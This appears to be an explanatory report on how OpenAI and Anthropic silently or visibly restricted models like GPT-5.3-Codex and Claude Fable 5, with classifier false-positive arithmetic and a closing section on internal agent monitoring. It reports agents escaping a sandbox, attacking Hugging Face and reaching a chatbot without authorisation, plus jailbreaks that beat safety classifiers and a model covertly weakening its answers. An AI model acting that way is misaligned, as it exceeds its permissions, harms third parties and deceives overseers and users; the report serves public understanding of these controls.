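Some OpenAI customers suspected they were getting a weaker model, and could confirm it because their own logs listed a different model from the one they had chosen. Users who suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening Claude never found good evidence for it.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its chatbot, ChatGPT, would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many liked for its warmth, complained that some replies sounded colder. A few inspected the data that ChatGPT sent to their browsers and found the name of another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the company was testing a system that switched models for single messages, and that ChatGPT would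 name the active model if a user asked. Users who hadn't noticed a switch would have no reason to ask.

### Why OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding tool Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately, while OpenAI delayed full access for outside developers because of the cybersecurity risk.

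OpenAI's safety policy classes a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. A scenario counted as complete if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

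OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level. The simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones, and the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI applied the restrictions anyway because it could not rule out the danger.

### What the classifiers looked for

OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as those to steal passwords from someone else's system. Many requests are harder to judge because a company's own security tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. OpenAI calls these "dual use", and the ones it classes as high-risk include requests to exploit flaws in complex ways or scan for them on a large scale.

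Two classifiers, models that sort requests or outputs into categories, monitored the conversations. A fast one picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower one then reasoned about that material and classed it as harmful, high-risk or acceptable. OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. Switching a request to a weaker model when a control is triggered is called a fallback. Anthropic later used a fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

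On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower classifier caught 77.8% of the risky prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI accepted the false positives to catch more of the dangerous requests.

Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than this test set, but it probably contains a much smaller share of dangerous requests, which makes a larger share of the flags wrong. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are high-risk, and the classifiers catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. They would flag 800 risky requests and 4,995 harmless ones. About 86% of the flags would be wrong, even though the classifiers would flag less than 0.6% of all requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex users, predicted that the measures would affect only "a very small portion of traffic".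 That could be true even if most of the people affected had done nothing risky.

OpenAI had warned that people who do security work might run into the safeguards while it adjusted them. Other programmers ran into them too. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected complaints from Codex's page on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. One user reported being flagged during routine work on a user interface, and another during a machine learning competition.

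The early checks also applied to whole accounts. According to Vaughan, OpenAI rerouted all of an account's requests after repeated flags. A developer whose work on a login page was repeatedly flagged might therefore find the next day that Codex had become worse at laying out buttons, with nothing in the results to show that a cybersecurity control was the cause.

### How one user found the switch

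In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News, a customer on OpenAI's Pro plan reported using GPT-5.3-Codex from the morning of February 12 and finding that in the afternoon it became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The customer then turned on Codex's detailed logs. The record of a response from 20:41 UTC had the status "completed" and no error, but the model listed was "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" rather than GPT-5.3-Codex.

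Slow responses alone would have been weak evidence of rerouting. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found the new model about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and guessed that launch-day demand was the cause. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), had described the model as 25% faster. If GPT-5.2 lacked that advantage, a job that took ten minutes on the new model would take twelve and a half minutes when rerouted to the older one. Busy servers can easily cause a longer delay.

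Codex users could tell whether a request had been rerouted by checking the model's name in a single response. Vaughan gives them a one-line command that sends a trivial request and prints the name of the model that answered. Claude users would have needed thousands of tasks to detect a modest decline from the results alone.

The customer asked whether others had seen the same thing and linked to GitHub issue 11561. OpenAI acknowledged that an error had caused its system to flag users wrongly. It fixed the error, and most of these users could return to GPT-5.3-Codex without doing anything.

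That fix could not end all mistaken rerouting, because classifiers that work as designed still produce false positives. Later in the *Ask HN* thread, a commenter, apparently the same customer, reported that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI, and that they could now recognise it quickly because the difference was so obvious.

### A silent switch or an error

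OpenAI started rerouting requests before most versions of Codex could display a notice. When it published *Cyber Safety*, only an early test version of the command-line program had one, and the company promised notices in all versions within days. Until then, developers using ordinary versions were switched to the weaker model without being told, though the rerouting was visible in the logs. Some users were angry that they weren't getting the model they were paying for.

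The missing notice mostly kept ordinary users from learning that their requests had been rerouted. Giving no notice can make a classifier harder to evade, because an attacker who doesn't know that a request was caught can't easily reword it until it gets through. But an attacker could read the model's name in the logs as easily as the Pro customer did. OpenAI treated the notices as unfinished work and did not defend their absence.

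Determined attackers had other ways around the controls. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of the system in which the slower classifier blocked risky content outright. Its testers took about ten hours to write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests. Testers recruited by OpenAI found 132 cases in which the classifier failed to block something it should have. The classifier still has some use, because repeated attempts can draw attention to an account, but these results weaken the case for making harmless users guess why their work has got worse.

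OpenAI planned a different response for businesses that use its models through the API. According to OpenAI's early wording, quoted in the forum thread, if suspicious activity passed a threshold, the company could temporarily revoke access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and requests would return an error with the code "cyber_policy".

Suppose a company has an AI agent fix bugs overnight. If OpenAI returns an error code, the company's software can recognise it, stop the job and alert an engineer, who can then contact OpenAI or choose another model. If OpenAI reroutes the requests to a weaker model without notice, the agent keeps working, and in the morning the staff review its code as if the stronger model had written it. To prevent this, the company's software would have to compare the model name in every response with the one requested.

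An error isn't always better for the user than a weaker model. A programmer mid-task may prefer slower, weaker help to none, provided that Codex displays a notice. An error can also affect people who did nothing to cause it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the current API documentation, explains that a business can label each request with an identifier for the end user who made it. Without these identifiers, the whole business can lose access because of one customer's suspicious requests. And because a block can result from accumulated activity, the request that receives the error may be harmless. An engineer can tell from the code "cyber_policy" which rule applied, but not which request triggered it.

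### Proving identity to get the model back

A developer who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who do security work. Individuals verified their identity online, and large companies could ask OpenAI to admit a whole team. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum user complained that verification meant handing over government identification and a selfie video, on top of paying $2,400 a year.

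Identity checks make sense for real security work. A classifier that reads only the conversation often can't distinguish a hired tester from an attacker, and knowing who the user is gives OpenAI some of the missing information. The checks also make it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under another name.

Verification is a poor remedy for the programmer who was laying out buttons, because the classifier had misread the work and the programmer's identity was never in doubt. Verification also hides the classifier's mistakes, because users who regain access this way have less reason to report them. OpenAI conceded that the program "may not be a good fit for everyone" and planned to check single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. It also asked users to report mistakes through Codex's feedback command. Vaughan quotes a reply thanking one user for such a report and promising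 to use it to tune the classifier.

### The safeguards after GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI withdrew both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers in June 2026, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. It made the control more visible for some of their successors in the GPT-5.6 family. In a help page from that month, OpenAI said Codex would show a message when a request needed an extra safety check, which could take time. The user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control".

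This design lets the user decide whether to trade quality for speed. But it can still affect a whole account, because a run of suspicious requests could temporarily trigger the check on every request to the affected models, even those unrelated to security. A shorter version of the page from July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, leaves out the retry option and the promise.

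In troubleshooting advice from August, OpenAI told even approved security customers that its systems might still "block, slow, or reroute" a request. These customers might see a message that the request had gone to a fallback model.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided trusted access into two tiers that August. Under the rules OpenAI listed in November, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Approved organisations can get Daybreak Red, which covers more models and riskier work.

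| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An individual who runs into a false positive on GPT-6.2 Sol therefore can't fix it by getting verified. They can switch to an older model on which Blue works, or send OpenAI support the exact message and the time it appeared.

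Approved users must turn on Daybreak in Codex, where it is off by default. Those who forget get the standard safeguards and may conclude that their approval failed. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access to Blue while correcting a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. In August, its troubleshooting advice offered no retries or appeals to people who had failed verification.

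The API still uses the cyber_policy error, now for models that OpenAI classes as High or Critical in cybersecurity. A block lasts up to seven days, and a business that thinks the block is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner. If a business has an agreement that OpenAI will not store its data, OpenAI also checks each of its requests separately, and the error can arrive after part of the answer has appeared.

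## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had safeguards that made its answers worse when users asked for certain kinds of help with AI development. Fable 5 still wrote these answers itself, so users could not have detected the change by finding a weaker model's name in their logs, as OpenAI's customers could.

### Three visible limits and a hidden one

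Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations that protect important software. Fable 5 was for everyone else and came with extra classifiers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic's launch post named three subjects that triggered this fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. The company admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would flag some harmless requests. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

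A fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety tests. The term means work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original system card passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would not hand these AI development requests to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Users could learn about the policy from the system card, but they could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Russia also announced its throttling of Twitter but gave users no notice when it took effect.

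### How to weaken a model at one subject

The system card named three methods as examples. One is prompt modification, which changes the text that reaches the model. For example, software could add an instruction to keep the answer general, while the user's screen showed only the question they typed.

A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. To make a steering vector, engineers can compare these numbers for two kinds of text, such as detailed and vague explanations, and calculate the average difference. Adding this difference while the model writes an answer pushes the answer toward one of the two kinds.

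Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and trains only those. In a common version, engineers attach two narrow grids of weights to each large grid. A 4,096-by-4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights, and two 4,096-by-8 grids add only 65,536, or 0.4%. A company can therefore run one copy of the model and switch on the extra weights for flagged requests.

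With any of these methods, the model can still write fluent and plausible answers. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that it expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended effect. The passage gave no figure for how much worse the affected answers would be.

Weakening one ability without damaging others proved difficult. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic compared these to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in an earlier model, which would try to give one answer but keep producing another. The failures came with what Anthropic calls apparent distress, so it monitored outward signs of distress and took measurements inside the model. The version it launched showed no more apparent distress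 than the unrestricted model, but this doesn't establish that the launched version had stopped causing reasoning errors.

### Who might have received a weakened answer

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Suppose that 2% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, such as a vague question or a mistake by the model. In a million answers, 20,000 would be poor for those reasons and another 300 because of the limit, so the limit would account for about 1.5% of poor answers. A user who always blamed an ordinary cause would be right more than 98% of the time, but couldn't rule out the limit for any particular poor answer.

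The average combines users whom the limit affected very differently. If all 300 weakened answers went to organisations that send 0.1% of the traffic, those organisations received 1,000 answers in total. The limit then weakened 30% of their answers and explains about 94% of their poor ones. If the affected organisations send 1% of the traffic, the limit still explains 60% of their poor answers. It explains none of the poor answers that everyone else received. An organisation could not reliably tell whether it was affected.

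*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on launch day. Ready, a developer, runs a small travel site and trained some of its search and ranking models. If Claude gave bad advice about one of those models, Ready could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution, or the hidden limit had taken effect.

The limit was probably not meant for Ready, since a travel site is far from frontier work. But Anthropic had given examples rather than a clear boundary, and techniques spread quickly from AI companies to small firms. Ready was adapting CLIP, a model that links images with text and had been a frontier research project five years earlier.

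The replay test that exposed the Russian throttle would be hard to copy here. Researchers could disguise a recorded download by inverting every bit and still send the same amount of data. Disguising a question about a training pipeline would change the question itself, and the answer might be better or worse for that reason alone. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would not show whether Fable 5 had been weakened either, because a weakened Fable 5 might still outperform Opus 4.8.

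### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wanted the limit because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build systems as dangerous as its own with weaker safeguards. It conceded that it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit also restrains companies that would ignore those terms.

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the limit until the policy caused an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation from the company's account for developers. The main argument was that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, as an attacker could with notices in OpenAI's Codex. Without notices, the only sign of the limit is the quality of the answers, which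 also varies for other reasons.

A safeguard that people can probe has to block a wider range of requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a cybersecurity classifier with a "safety margin", meaning that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the edge of the blocked area then reaches only the harmless requests in the margin. But blocking those harmless requests produces false positives. Anthropic defended secrecy by arguing that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so the company could release it sooner and with very few false positives.

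As a hypothetical example of this trade between secrecy and precision, suppose 200 of every million requests really concern frontier LLM development. A hidden classifier flags all 200 and 100 harmless requests, while a visible classifier with a wide margin flags all 200 and 1,300 harmless ones. Each hidden false positive is likely to do more damage, since a user who sees a notice can reword the request or switch to another company's model, but one who gets no notice may spend days on a training run that fails because of bad advice. If each visible false positive wastes ten minutes, all 1,300 waste about 217 hours. The 100 hidden ones waste more than that if they average over two hours and ten minutes each.

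The probing argument is sound within limits, but it was a weak justification for this policy. Anthropic had announced the limit publicly, so serious competitors knew to look for it. They also have the staff and equipment to measure whether a suggested change makes training faster, which a small firm may not. Secrecy would still have slowed them, especially if they had never seen the model work on these problems without the limit. It would have confused small firms and academics much more.

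Anthropic's wish to release Fable 5 quickly explains the hidden limits more convincingly than the idea that secrecy protects a model better overall. Anthropic emphasised in its statement that it had wanted a quick release, and it had run classifiers for harmful biology and chemistry on all its recent leading models. If secrecy gave better protection, the obvious place to use it would have been cybersecurity and biology, where someone who gets past the safeguards could do immediate harm, but Anthropic used visible safeguards for both.

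### Objections from researchers

Willison found Anthropic's justification close to science fiction and disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Many AI researchers reacted the same way within hours of the release. Goldman reports that they included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic.

The secrecy removed a way to correct mistakes. A biologist whose harmless question falls back to Opus 4.8 can complain, and Anthropic can use the complaint to improve the classifier. Someone whose harmless question about model training got a weakened answer would not know to complain. Anthropic could still examine flagged requests itself, but the person who wrote a request often knows best what it was for. Users also could not check Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives.

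Researchers also had to wonder whether results they got with Fable 5's help were reliable. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Claude would now become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Safety research has a similar problem because much of it involves training language models. A researcher might abandon a good new safety technique because it failed in an experiment whose code Fable 5 had weakened.

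The visible fallbacks show that a result is easier to interpret when a safeguard leaves a record. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials had fallen back to Opus 4.8, which probably explains much of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but may not explain all of it. If the fallback trials had matched Opus 4.8's average and the others had matched Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard, or changing models partway through a task may have lowered the score. Without the record of fallbacks, a tester might have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at coding.

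Critics also suspected Anthropic of protecting its business. Nathan Lambert, who builds AI models that anyone can download, made this charge in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the cybersecurity and biology limits frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to them, and he considered them consistent because users were notified. He asked why AI research didn't have the same kind of classifier and concluded that the hidden limit had more to do with Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

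A commercial motive for these safety measures is hard to dismiss, because a heading in the system card calls them "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic could profit from the restrictions and still be right about the danger. But secrecy made the suspicion harder to answer, because outsiders could not see which work Anthropic was restricting. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies.

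A company could also extend a hidden limit without anyone outside noticing. If Anthropic had extended this one from 0.03% to 0.3% of traffic, the share of poor answers in the earlier example would have risen from 2.03% to 2.3%. By the same standard as the earlier calculations, a tester would have needed about 46,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference. There is no evidence that Anthropic planned such an extension, but users would have had to trust that it had not happened.

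### The reversal

Within two days of the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. It apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests about frontier LLM development would go to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did, and users would see a notice every time.

The system card, which Anthropic revised on June 11, describes how the safeguards now report what they do. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a notice names the model that answered. The API by default blocks the request and returns a refusal with a category code that software can read. Developers can write software to handle the code, or they can choose automatic fallback to another model, and the response then records the switch. Some other Claude products always fall back automatically and log an event each time.

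An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic had predicted this when it argued for secrecy. It did not say how many more to expect.

Willison welcomed the reversal but thought Anthropic should drop the limit on AI development altogether. In a note added to the Interconnects article, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 about the new arrangement, and the model's answers favoured it over the hidden one but still raised some concerns.

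### The June export order

Anthropic had to withdraw the model shortly after the visible safeguard started. On the afternoon of June 12, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

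The order concerned cybersecurity, not the limit on AI development. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

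It is very hard to judge how the switch to a visible safeguard affected users. The hidden version lasted about two days, and the visible one was in place for at most a day or two before the suspension. When Fable 5 came back, it also had a stricter cybersecurity classifier. People who build AI models spend much of their time writing and debugging code, so an AI engineer who saw more fallbacks in July could have been triggering either safeguard. The engineer could tell which one from the category codes on the API, but not from a notice that gave only the replacement model's name.

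The Amazon case fits part of Anthropic's argument. Someone got past a visible safeguard, and the company widened it, which interfered with harmless requests. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the notices helped the researchers. They might have found the same technique if the safeguard had been hidden, since anyone can see whether a model has identified a real flaw.

### False positives since July

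Anthropic has since narrowed some of the visible safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Visible fallback for frontier LLM development | More false positives possible, no figure |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
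| September 1 | New cybersecurity rules and classifier in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained it. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now stay with Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to an Opus model, now the newer Opus 5.

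Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% figure for cybersecurity in one place as a drop in false positives and in another as a drop in all interventions. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Requests that Anthropic no longer forbids can't trigger a fallback, so this part of the drop doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to act than Opus 5's.

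In the Fable 5.1 announcement, Anthropic presents the more precise safeguards as a response to customers' complaints. This supports the critics' point about feedback, since customers could complain about these fallbacks only because they saw them. It is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives and might have done so without the complaints.

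The announcements of August and September give no comparable figure for requests about AI development. The Fable 5.1 announcement covers biology, cybersecurity and distillation but does not mention the limit on frontier LLM work. The November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. In it, Anthropic also invites organisations in those two fields to apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions. They apply through two verification programs that Anthropic had recently expanded, neither of which is meant for people who build language models.

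## Bandwidth limits, agent monitoring and a research pause inside AI companies

AI companies also put controls on their own staff. An employee who suspects that a control is slowing a job can ask the security team, which a customer who suspected Claude Fable 5's hidden limit could not do. But Anthropic's limits on outbound data could slow a large transfer without giving the employee an obvious reason to suspect them. OpenAI reviews its coding agents' work after they finish, so the review doesn't delay them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also stopped some of its research outright, which staff would be unlikely to mistake for a technical fault.

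### Anthropic's limits on outbound data

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules than it had applied to any earlier model. The company adopted them as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls, many of which were already common at security-conscious companies. A more experimental control capped how fast data could leave the computers that hold a model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

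A bandwidth cap helps protect a model's weights because they take up a lot of space. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills 2,000 GB. A thief who got past every other defence would still have to move all of that over the network, which takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). At 1 Gbit/s it takes almost four and a half hours, so the security team has ten times as long to notice the traffic and block it. A cap would hardly delay the theft of a small file, such as a list of passwords.

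Anthropic has not published its limits, so the numbers in this example are invented. A common way to cap traffic is a token bucket, which gives a system an allowance of data that it can send at full speed. Sending data uses up the allowance, which refills at a steady rate until it is full. Once the allowance runs out, the system can send data only as fast as the allowance refills.

Suppose a research cluster has a 10 Gbit/s link and a 100 GB allowance that refills at 1 Gbit/s, or 0.125 GB per second. The cluster can send at most 100 + 0.125*t* GB in *t* seconds, so a 500 GB job takes (500 − 100) / 0.125 = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

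| Transfer | No cap | Cap, with a full allowance at the start | Cap, with an empty allowance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 6 min 40 s |
| 500 GB | 6 min 40 s | 53 min 20 s | 1 h 7 min |
| 2,000 GB | 26 min 40 s | 4 h 13 min | 4 h 27 min |

An engineer who wants to send 500 GB of results to a partner might try 50 GB first. The test takes 40 seconds, so the engineer expects the full transfer to take less than seven minutes. But after a minute and a half, the transfer slows to a tenth of its initial speed, as it might if the partner's disks could not keep up.

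Repeating the test can make the cause harder to find. Right after the big job, the same 50 GB test takes almost seven minutes. If the engineer then spends six minutes writing to the partner's support desk, the allowance refills enough for the next test to take 40 seconds, and the partner seems to have fixed something. If colleagues share the allowance, one person's backup can slow another's export. An average would hide all this, because one 500 GB job a day averages less than 5% of the sustained limit. Averages also hide CPU limits that pause programs while usage looks low.

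A notice such as "outbound limit reached" would not weaken the cap, because a thief who saw it would still have to move the same amount of data at the same low speed.

Staff may have more reason to complain as the limits get stricter. Anthropic expects to lower them until stealing the weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult, but a low cap slows legitimate transfers just as much. If stealing the 2,000 GB model took 30 days under a cap with no burst allowance, a 500 GB research job would take seven and a half days. Staff with such jobs would need an exemption, and the security team would have to track every exemption it granted. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

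Anthropic says that to introduce the caps, it had to work out what data was leaving its systems and how, and that this has already made it better at detecting and responding to threats. It said its new code review rules would not significantly slow its engineers, but it did not say whether the caps slowed staff. Either the caps delay staff very little, or the company did not measure or publish the delays.

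Another of the new controls is much easier to recognise. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This can also delay work, but the employee knows why.

The purpose of the caps was less clear, even inside the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a personal account by an Anthropic employee who works on its safety policy. Karnofsky considers the caps a reasonable bet but worries that they drew effort away from many small, unglamorous security improvements. He also describes confusion about what the 2025 security rules were for. Some people thought the rules should prevent theft even by technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets without the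 caps. An engineer who asked why a cap was necessary might therefore have got different answers from different colleagues.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents, which are models that write code, run it and decide what to do next. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI employee on the forum LessWrong, summarises how the company checked these agents in March 2026. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, for 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes, though the employee did not name the team responsible.

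IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor reviewed sessions after they ended. Reviewing a session afterward adds no waiting time. If an agent took 200 actions in a 40-minute session, a monitor that spent ten seconds checking each action before allowing it would add about 33 minutes, a delay the engineer would surely notice.

But it also comes too late to prevent the first harm. If the agent deletes the wrong folder five minutes into the session, the monitor starts reading 35 minutes later. If the reviewer's 30 minutes run from the end of the session, the reviewer may not see the case until 65 minutes after the deletion. The reviewer can then restore the folder from a backup and prevent a repeat. A private file uploaded to the public internet is much harder to take back, and OpenAI's monitor had caught agents attempting such uploads.

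The employee reported no real cases of sabotage or scheming. The agents mostly seemed too eager to finish their tasks. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised something worse. A commenter noted that the monitor had flagged everything staff reported independently, but called this a weak test. The employee replied that an agent would first have to plan an attack on the monitor, and that its reasoning would probably reveal the plan. OpenAI was nevertheless giving high priority to harder tests. Another commenter asked whether a model could be trusted to report on itself, and was told that several monitors, including older models, read each session.

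The 99.9% coverage figure applied only to coding agents, and the missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. In a million sessions, up to 1,000 would go unreviewed, and they could all belong to the same few people. In August, after agents in its research systems had attacked another company, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which a model used tools.

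OpenAI had also stopped using one model internally that July while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the problem in detail, but argued that if a model will break rules to complete a task, better monitoring doesn't fix the underlying fault.

### What OpenAI stopped and when it resumed

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, an AI company. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and that hundreds had joined the attack.

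OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The halted work included some reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Other restrictions applied to Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety policy.

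| Period in 2026 | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access | A separate safety check of each workload, with changes where necessary |
| Two weeks from late July | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Stronger, tested research environments and wider monitoring |
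| From August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | A move to an environment that met them |
| Late September to October 1 | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Confirmation that a newly found gap was closed, and further attempts to break the system |

A researcher whose run would not start on July 21 could easily have guessed why, but by mid-August it was harder to tell which restriction applied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own post, OpenAI says it halted some work immediately after the Hugging Face incident. Both can be true, because the company was also responding to Astra. The difference mattered to staff because an Astra run had to wait for the strictest environment, whereas a run with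 a weaker model might need only a smaller change. A researcher who saw only the message "paused for security" would not have known what to fix.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on August 18, while the company ran smaller ones to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI also now uses small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

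An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first detected it, so even this faster monitoring might not prevent the first harm, though it does limit how long the harm can continue. The rule also sets in advance what happens when nobody is sure, so a tired engineer at 3 a.m. does not have to argue for stopping an expensive run. The research team gets the alert too, so its members know why their run has stopped and can help show that it was harmless.

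On September 20, an agent got unauthorised access to a public chatbot from inside a test environment. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Kahn concluded that the August measures had been insufficient. That is hard to dispute, although this incident appears to have been much smaller than the July attack.

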